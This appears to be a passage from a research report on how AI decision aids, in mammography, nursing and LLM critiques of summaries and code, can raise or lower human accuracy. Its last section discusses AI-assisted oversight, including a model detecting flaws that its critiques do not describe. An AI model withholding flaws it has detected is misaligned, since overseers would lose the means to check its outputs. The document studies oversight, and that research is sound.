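A high $t$ can also come from putting easier and harder cases in the same class. For example, a class might be half easier cases, on which the aid and the reader each fail 10% of the time, and half harder cases, on which each fails 90% of the time. Even if the reader never looks at the aid's output, the reader fails 82% of the time when the aid fails, because those are usually the harder cases, and 18% of the time when the aid succeeds. The class then has a $t$ of 0.64, though the aid has no influence on the reader.

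That artefact would make a forecast wrong. The aid's error rate in this class is 50%, and the formula predicts that cutting it to 5% would lower the joint failure rate from 50% to about 21%, but the joint failure rate would stay at 50%. Dividing cases into finer classes helps, but Strigini and colleagues concede that separating the aid's real influence from the effect of mixed difficulty within a class may take larger trials than anyone can run.

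### The break-even point

A simple extension of the 2003 model turns it into a test for harm. Let $u$ be the unaided failure rate on the same class of cases. Then $g = u - s$ is what people gain when the aid is right, and $l = f - u$ is what they lose when it is wrong. Since $t = g + l$, the aid changes accuracy by

$$u - (s + m\,t) = g - m\,(g + l) = (1-m)\,g - m\,l$$

When $g$ and $l$ are both positive, this is negative, and the aid does harm, once

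$$m > \frac{g}{g+l}$$

Suppose an aid has an error rate of 5% on easy cases, where it raises accuracy by 6 points when right and lowers it by 20 when wrong. It would start to do harm at an error rate of 23%, so at 5% it helps, raising accuracy by an average of $0.95 \times 6 - 0.05 \times 20 = 4.7$ points. On hard cases its error rate is 50%, and it raises accuracy by 12 points when right and lowers it by 20 when wrong. The break-even error rate there is 37.5%, so the aid lowers accuracy by an average of 4 points. If 90% of cases are easy, average accuracy across all cases still rises by 3.8 points. It would fall only if more than half of the cases were hard.

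If $g$ is negative and $l$ is positive, people do worse even when the aid is right, so the aid does harm at any error rate. If $g$ is positive and $l$ is negative, the aid helps at any error rate.

The formula works only if the unaided rate is the same on the cases the aid gets right and those it gets wrong. Otherwise, $t$ also includes the gap that would exist without the aid. In the chest X-ray study by Solomon and colleagues, the 37-point gap consists of a gain of 19 points where the AI was right, a loss of minus 3 (that is, a gain of 3) where it was wrong, and a baseline difference of 21. Attributing all 37 points to the aid would give a break-even point when there appears to be none.

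### What moves the break-even point

People can only gain from correct advice if they would otherwise have been wrong, and only lose from wrong advice if they would have been right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this to sort decisions made after an unaided first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right resist wrong advice. Write $a$ for the first, and $b$ for the share who give in to wrong advice, which is one minus relative self-reliance. For a choice between two options,

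$$g = a\,u, \qquad l = b\,(1-u), \qquad \text{break-even error rate} = \frac{a\,u}{a\,u + b\,(1-u)}$$

If people can't tell good advice from bad, $a$ equals $b$ and the break-even error rate is $u$. Whether they follow advice always or one time in three, they gain only from an aid that errs less often than they do. Following it less often shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the break-even rate stays the same. It rises only if people follow correct advice more often than wrong advice. For example, if people fail 30% of the time alone, switch to correct advice 60% of the time and give in to wrong advice 30% of the time, the break-even error rate rises from 30% to 46%. In practice, the gap can be modest. Xu and colleagues found that raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was wrong.

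An aid therefore has more room to help on hard cases, where $u$ is high. But it can become harmful if its error rate rises faster than people's own as cases get harder, which might happen if an assistant shares the blind spots of the model it is checking.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, estimated a break-even point by pooling 34 comparisons of aided and unaided performance. The comparisons came from 12 studies of tasks such as flying, driving and baggage screening. The researchers fitted a line to the benefit of each aid against its reliability, the share of its outputs that were right. The fitted benefit was zero at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon had put the break-even point at 70%.

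A universal cut-off of 65% or 70% is a rough guide at best. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit, as one would expect if $g$ and $l$ differ from task to task. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, put the threshold for recognising types of vehicle at around 55%. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's discrimination, but a 60% reliable aid did not.

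The break-even point can move with the operator's workload, even within one task. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable, with mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other. When pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure, and those with alerts reacted faster. When they were busy inspecting a target, pilots without alerts caught 92% of failures, compared with 42% for those whose alerts gave mostly false alarms and 58% for those whose alerts mostly missed failures.

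Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the drop is large. The group with many false alarms is more instructive because its system announced nearly all the real failures. When busy, its pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4 seconds in the group with few false alarms, and they missed some failures that the system had correctly announced. For them, $g$ itself was probably negative. A calculation that treats misses and false alarms separately can overlook this, because the aid's false alarms caused pilots to miss real failures.

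### New information and its misuse

The break-even formula can locate harm but doesn't explain it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of assistance by cause instead. They compare the average loss, meaning the cost of errors, that a person suffers alone and with the AI. For common measures such as squared error, they prove that

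$$\text{loss alone} - \text{loss with AI} = \text{value of the new information} - \text{penalty for misusing it}$$

The first term on the right is the most an ideal reasoner could gain from the AI's signal on top of what the person already knows. The penalty is the average gap between the ideal reasoner's decision and the person's. The AI does harm when the penalty is larger than this gain. The penalty is zero for an ideal reasoner, so extra information can never make its decisions worse on average.

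Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse in detail, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence, a flag from both raises it to 83.1%. If they read the same X-ray and always reach the same verdict, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation believes it is 83.1%.

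How much evidence has to overlap before this does harm? Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For numerical estimates judged by squared error, Amin and colleagues find that below one half, even a weak AI helps someone who ignores the overlap completely. Above one half, the AI does harm until its precision $\tau_A$ (the inverse of its variance) passes a threshold:

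$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, and $\tau_H$ is the precision of the person's own evidence. If both are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. An AI with a precision of 0.6 lowers the expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.491, while one with a precision of 0.2 raises it to 0.504. That increase is tiny, so mild double-counting is unlikely to explain losses as large as those in the drone experiment.

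*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, covers yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, $\beta$, the weight people give the AI relative to the proper weight. An aid can harm people who ignore overlap once $\lambda > 1 - \beta/2$. Distrust can therefore protect them from a weak aid that mostly repeats what they know, but it also makes them underuse a strong one.

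Kong and colleagues tested the model on 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older AI models. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and by the formula, AI help harms people this distrustful only if overlap exceeds 0.86. Kong and colleagues estimated overlap at 0.07 for the stronger AI model and 0.13 for the weaker, so the experiment was far from the conditions in which the theory predicts harm. They also didn't separate easy questions from hard ones, so accuracy could have fallen on some hard questions despite the 21-point average gain.

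The 2003 model requires failure rates for every class, but no theory of how people reason. The Bayesian account can predict harm from overlap and trust if people gather the same evidence themselves with or without the AI. An overseer who skims a page because the assistant flagged nothing on it breaks that condition. They have less information than they would without the assistant, so they could do worse even if they weigh the remaining evidence perfectly.

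### When people adapt

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model this withdrawal of effort. In their model, a worker with limited time chooses between working carefully on each project and finishing more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output. If the worker overrates it, effort can fall so quickly that a better AI lowers output over some range. A worker who underrates the AI still gains from improvements, but more slowly.

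The same thing can happen in the break-even formula, because $g$, $l$ and $t$ describe how people behave with a particular aid at a particular time. Suppose the invented aid's error rate on hard cases falls from 50% to 40%. If people behave as before, the loss on those cases shrinks from 4 points to 0.8. If they check the aid less because it has improved, so that a wrong output now loses them 30 points instead of 20 while $g$ stays at 12, the loss grows to 4.8 points.

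We can know $l$ without knowing how to reduce it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a single cause where there may be several, and that training or procedures based on that idea may fail to address some of them.

Strigini and colleagues expected their forecasts to hold for small changes to the aid and to become less reliable for large ones. They thought the forecasts might hold in screening, because cancers are rare and the software missed few of them, so readers would hardly notice an improvement and wouldn't change how they worked. But readers may be just as slow to notice when an aid gets worse, as some were in the 2004 experiment with less reliable prompts.

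## Modern AI advice to radiologists and nurses

Current AI systems detect more cancers than the screening software of the 1990s. They usually do more than mark the film, and may suggest a rating, a probability or a decision, which is much closer to the judgement the reader has to make. By the break-even formula, an aid that errs less often should do less harm, unless people come to trust it so much that each error harms their performance more.

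### A suggested rating

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

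| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Gaps of 37 to 60 points are very large, but they measure how much readers depended on the AI, not whether it made them worse. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers acknowledged having no readings without AI for comparison. Case difficulty probably explains less of these gaps than it does in the chest X-ray study by Solomon and colleagues, where a real AI failed on images that were harder anyway. The mammography study simulated its AI, so the errors need not fall on the harder films.

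Even so, much of the gap could come from the benefit of correct suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have rated only 25% of the films correctly alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 55 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 5. A figure that low is conceivable, since these readers rated their own skill at a median of two out of ten and the AI's accuracy at nine.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use have error rates far below 12 in 40. Such a high rate exaggerates how often an aid would mislead readers in practice, but it may understate how readily they would follow a wrong suggestion, because frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious.

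It is also unclear whether people trust a machine more than they trust a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Readers can evidently reject an AI's wrong opinion in some settings, but the crude accuracy of the final decisions in that study was still lower when the AI had read first.

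### How the wording of a message changes misses

Showing a plain message beside an unmarked film might avoid the side effects of older software, which drew attention to particular spots. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this on 152 students, who first learned to recognise a tumour in a mammogram. In each of four experiments, a different group searched 300 films, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had copied in from another image. The computer flagged 20 of the films with cancer and 90 of the 270 healthy ones.

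| Experiment | Message on flagged films | Message on other films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | none |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | none |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Across the four experiments, students missed more of the cancers that the computer had not flagged. The difference was greater in the two experiments where every film carried a message than in those where only flagged films did, and students in those first two also missed more cancers overall (p = 0.007). Telling people that a film is clear therefore seems to reassure them more than showing no message.

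Patterson and Kunar call the difference between flagged and unflagged cancers over-reliance. This report calls it dependence because their study had no group without messages. Some of that dependence was reasonable, since a flagged film had an 18% chance of containing a cancer and an unflagged film had a 5% chance.

Their results also show why an aid that produces more dependence isn't always worse. Students depended more on the aid when it said "present" than when it said "likely", but those who saw "Cancer Present" on flagged films and nothing on the rest missed the fewest cancers. Students also distinguished cancers from healthy films better with the firmer wording (p = 0.03). Students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged films missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar suspect that something inflated the misses in that experiment, but could not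 identify it.

### The same readers with and without AI

The eye-tracking study mentioned earlier has the control that these experiments lack. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from the UK screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

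AuntMinnie reports that median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p = 0.002). This 32-point drop is larger than the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers in the 2004 experiment with older prompts. These cancers were hard for the AI but not especially hard for the readers, who caught most of them alone, so their sensitivity had a lot of room to fall.

Gaze changed much less. On the same cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked at many of these tumours and decided against recall, although averages over a whole film could hide a failure to look at one spot.

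On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. On one healthy film, it showed two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on that film when reading alone, but only two did with AI. Readers may have taken a low score as a sign that the marked region was not very suspicious.

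Both changes could also have occurred because readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of a second reading. The set also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also tested radiologists first without AI and then with it, on a larger set of cases. Three radiologists shared the double reading for 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discussed any case that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated the process with a commercial AI system.

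| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 67% | 86% |
| Accuracy on this set | 74% | 80% |
| Mean reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists caught 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had caught. By the signal detection formulas, they became better at telling cancers from healthy cases (d′ rose from about 1.33 to 1.75), but their threshold for calling a case cancer also rose (c went from −0.21 to 0.20). With the same improvement and their earlier threshold, they would have caught about 86% of the cancers.

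The software's developers and the researchers chose a threshold that matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the readers' own thresholds moved towards it. This was too strict for a set in which half the women had cancer. An assistant tuned for routine outputs could shift an overseer's threshold in the same way on a batch with unusually many flaws.

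Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' counts do not clearly support their claim that AI errors more often led readers to drop a correct suspicion when the signs of cancer were subtle, such as a distortion in the tissue, than when they were plain, such as calcifications. Readers withdrew 23% of their flags on films with a distortion and 8% on films with calcifications, but most of the withdrawals on distortions were correct. Readers wrongly withdrew 5% to 6% of their flags for either sign.

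Tumour size is no better as a measure of difficulty. The net loss was 15 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm and 6 larger ones, but the smaller cancers were not harder for these radiologists, who had caught 83% of them without AI, compared with 79% of the larger ones.

Individual readers wrongly withdrew 57 flags on cancers, 54 of them on films they had originally placed in BI-RADS category 3, the least suspicious category in which they flagged more than a few films. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals. The UK trial of older prompts showed that experts often change their minds on a second reading, and they presumably do so most on films they were unsure about. A second reading without AI would have shown how many of the 54 reversals the AI caused.

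### Who loses when the AI is wrong

If the best readers lose the most from AI, as the UK trial suggested, a hospital might give it only to its weaker readers. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists benefit. In their study, 140 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without AI and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, from 0 to 100. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and a reference probability, so an effect of +1 means AI brought the estimates one point closer to the reference.

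The effect of AI assistance ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points across radiologists, whose average error without AI was between about 6 and 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict the effect. A model combining all three predicted which half of the radiologists would gain more, but that half gained 0.07 points and the other half gained 0.09.

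Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict the effect of AI either, once Yu and colleagues removed regression to the mean by measuring skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. The radiologists with the lowest unaided error lost 0.25 points with AI, and the confidence interval included zero. When Yu and colleagues repeated the analysis using the same cases for both measurements, the lowest-error group appeared to lose 1.15 points.

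The same objection applies to the estimate for the six best readers in the UK trial, and the result from Yu and colleagues shows how large the illusion can be. But their result does not refute the UK finding. They did not test whether skilled radiologists lose more on difficult cases in particular, and an average over all cases could hide a loss confined to a few.

Other studies do find that experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but Dratsch and colleagues saw a similar difference between beginners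 and experts. The median radiologist in the chest X-ray study had six years' experience, so experience may matter most in the early years of practice.

The size of the AI's error predicted the effect of its assistance much better than anything about the radiologist. Compared with working unaided, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI was within 20 points of the reference probability. When the AI was more than 80 points off, which was rare, the estimates became 16.8 points worse. The direction of the AI's error also mattered.

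| AI's estimate compared with the reference | Effect on radiologists' estimates |
|---|---|
| 60–80 points too low | −3.6 (not significant) |
| 40–60 too low | +2.1 |
| 20–40 too low | +2.7 |
| 0–20 too low | +2.5 |
| 0–20 too high | +0.4 |
| 20–40 too high | −2.9 |
| 40–60 too high | −5.0 |
| 60–80 too high | −7.0 |
| 80–100 too high | −16.8 |

An aid's error does less damage, and may even help, when it points in the opposite direction to the person's own. Suppose the reference probability is 50%, a radiologist alone would say 90%, and the AI says 10%. The AI's estimate is 40 points too low, but a radiologist who moves halfway towards it arrives at the right answer. Yu and colleagues caution against using this pattern to draw conclusions about how radiologists think, because the AI's error is related to how likely the finding was in the first place.

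The pattern also doesn't mean that missed findings are harmless, because the measure is based on how close a radiologist's estimates are to the reference. A radiologist can improve on it by becoming less alarmed about many doubtful findings while missing a few real ones. When Yu and colleagues instead measured how well radiologists separated patients with a finding from those without it, the relation to AI error was less clear.

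### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the rest. The experiment compared four displays: one without AI, one with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, one with AI annotations highlighting relevant vital signs, and one with both.

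Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% is possible if performance means how much more concern a nurse shows for emergencies than for other patients. At 100% the nurse shows equal concern for both, and beyond that the nurse shows more concern for the non-emergencies. This fits the report by Morey and colleagues that nurses with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

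Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed nurses to the evidence. Annotations alone helped and harmed in the same ways as the predictions, but less. Further analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

The harm was concentrated in cases that were hard for the algorithm but that nurses without AI had handled easily. Misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' advantage on these cases. A hospital that had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might instead have expected each to cover the other's weaknesses.

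Morey and colleagues used a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which is meant to reveal such losses before an organisation adopts a system. Testers choose cases on which the AI's performance ranges from very good to badly misleading, and have people judge them with and without the AI's help. They compare human performance at each level of AI performance rather than averaging over all the cases. A graph plots human performance against AI performance, with a line for each display.

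If the line for an aid starts below the unaided line and ends above it, people would do better without the aid to the left of where the lines cross. The crossing shows how wrong an aid can be on a single case before it does harm, whereas the break-even error rate concerns the average over many cases. An aid that is usually slightly wrong could have the same average effect as one that is usually right but occasionally disastrous, but their graphs would look very different.

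The method needs a wide range of cases, and ten is a small number. With hundreds of participants, testers can estimate precisely how people respond to those ten patients, but they learn little about how people would respond to another ten. The patient on whom the AI was most misleading may also have been unusual in other ways. Because the testers deliberately include the AI's worst failures, the result can't be used to estimate how often nurses would meet them on a ward.

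Evidence from hospitals is more favourable. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, followed 9,938 patients at a hospital that introduced AI warnings as part of a wider intervention. The intervention was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. The study was not randomised and did not measure nurses' judgement separately. It does not contradict the experiment, because a warning system can help most patients while misleading staff about a few.

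### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that modern AI improves screening comes from a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and pointed out suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

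| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the researchers had planned to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial met its main goal.

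Interval cancers are the best available measure of hard cases in real screening. Laboratory researchers can count missed cancers because they know which films contain them, but in a clinic nobody knows that a reader has missed a tumour until something reveals it. An interval cancer in the control group is one that the radiologists did not catch without AI, and its discovery doesn't depend on whether AI would have marked it.

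The sensitivity figure is less informative about hard cases than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had the control group's rate of interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these additional cancers might have become dangerous before the next screening, but others might not have become dangerous by then, or ever. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the patient.

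Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure because many were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% had been plainly missed and another 22% had shown small but significant signs. In 41%, even a reader who knew about the cancer saw nothing suspicious. An AI model marked the correct spot in 35% of the 46 cases.

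So a change in how well readers detect subtle cancers could be hard to see in the total number of interval cancers. If only 39% of the Swedish control group's interval cancers were catchable, as those 46 cases suggest, an 18% rise in all interval cancers could mean a 46% rise in the catchable ones. The trial's best estimate is a fall in interval cancers, and nothing in it suggests that AI made detection worse, but it can't rule out a substantial loss on the catchable cancers.

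### From a screening programme to its readers

The Swedish trial compared two ways of organising screening. The programme did better overall with AI, but individual radiologists could still have done worse on some cancers. Suppose there are 100 cancers and the AI marks 85 of them. Without AI, radiologists catch 65 of those 85 and 9 of the other 15. With AI, they catch 75 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15. Sensitivity rises from 74% to 81%, about as much as it did in Sweden, but the radiologists miss a third of the unmarked cancers they would have caught alone.

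These numbers are invented, and the trial's overall rates are equally consistent with no such loss. To tell whether there was one, researchers would need to know how often radiologists caught the cancers that the AI had scored low, and how often unaided radiologists caught comparable ones. To find comparable cancers, they could run the same software on the control group's mammograms afterwards, without showing anyone the results. Even then, part of any loss might be due to having one reader instead of two.

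A Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closer to testing individual readers, because only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram in Korea. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and that they did not recall significantly more women when using AI. This is good evidence that AI can help a single reader find more cancers overall, but the reader could still miss more of the cancers that the AI fails to mark.

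Better software will not necessarily shrink that group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in Sweden with a newer one on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but radiologists were already catching these. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single reader, with a score indicating lower risk.

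## AI-written critiques of summaries and code

Mammography software marks a place or gives a score, and the person reading the scan has to work out what is wrong there. A language model can write a critique that names a specific flaw, such as a summary leaving out the ending of a story or a function using the wrong variable. The overseer can then check the text or code to see whether the critique is right. This makes critiques one of the most promising ways to help people supervise AI, and the early experiments with them went well.

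### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers wrote down every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click.

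The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people the researchers had asked to include a flaw that readers would struggle to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary type and condition, so nobody judged the same text twice. The study therefore has a separate unaided group working on the same cases, which many studies of assistance lack.

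With critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws and took no longer overall. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries are the best test, because the people who hid the flaws could check whether labellers found them. Labellers found 45% of these flaws with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 4 and 32 points.

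Labellers might have raised more objections with critiques only because they accepted whatever critiques the model gave them. To check this, the people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They approved 71% of the objections made with critiques and 73% of those made without. Labellers were not noticeably less accurate with critiques, but they made more objections, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

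Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their task was fairly easy. It took people ten minutes at most, so the results provide little evidence about work that people cannot check at all. They also asked labellers to choose between summaries. Critiques written by people improved those choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. The evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people reach the right overall judgement, which is often what an overseer has to provide.

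### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A model may be able to tell that a summary is flawed but fail to write a critique that identifies the flaw. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues used the same model in two ways to pick the better of two summaries. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each summary was flawed, and the researchers kept the summary with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less damaging critique.

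If the model could describe every flaw it detected, the second method should have worked at least as well as the first. It worked less well, and the gap was about the same for larger and smaller models.

Some of the gap may not come from flaws that anyone could describe. For example, the model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and give that person's summaries a low score without detecting a particular mistake. The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but on addition and reading comprehension the critiques did better than the model's direct estimates, perhaps because a person was checking them.

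Where the gap exists, the model may have detected a flaw even if it wrote no critique. The assistant could also display its estimated probability of a flaw, but a number alone would give the overseer nothing to check.

### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described them, and then rated critiques of the altered code.

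The researchers tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The natural bugs are more realistic, but a human reviewer had already caught each one, and they were easier to spot and less severe on average. The researchers compared the critic with human contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

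CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. In blind comparisons, people preferred the model's reviews more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include real bugs, but also false ones.

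In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could keep, edit or delete its comments or add their own. Raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. The joint reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing bad objections. People can evidently check many of a critic's claims, but here they found little that the critic had missed.

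The critic could also point people to problems others had overlooked. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, which were probably worse than average.

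Training on planted flaws can create new blind spots. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out of its critiques many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### What people miss when the critic misses it too

Neither OpenAI study reports how often aided and unaided people found the flaws the critic did not name. As in the Swedish screening trial, the overall gain could therefore hide a loss on those flaws. Saunders and colleagues published the critiques labellers saw along with the hidden flaws, so others could make this comparison for the summaries.

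A side experiment by McAleese and colleagues comes closer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The critics couldn't spot the bugs, and their critiques did not significantly change how often people chose correctly. There was no sign of harm, but the contractors knew that one solution was wrong, so a critique that missed the bug could not have persuaded them that both were sound.

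In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems, ranging from logic errors to misleading documentation, in small programs and had 29 experienced developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and the rest starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written these complete reviews themselves but presented them as the work of an AI.

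| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

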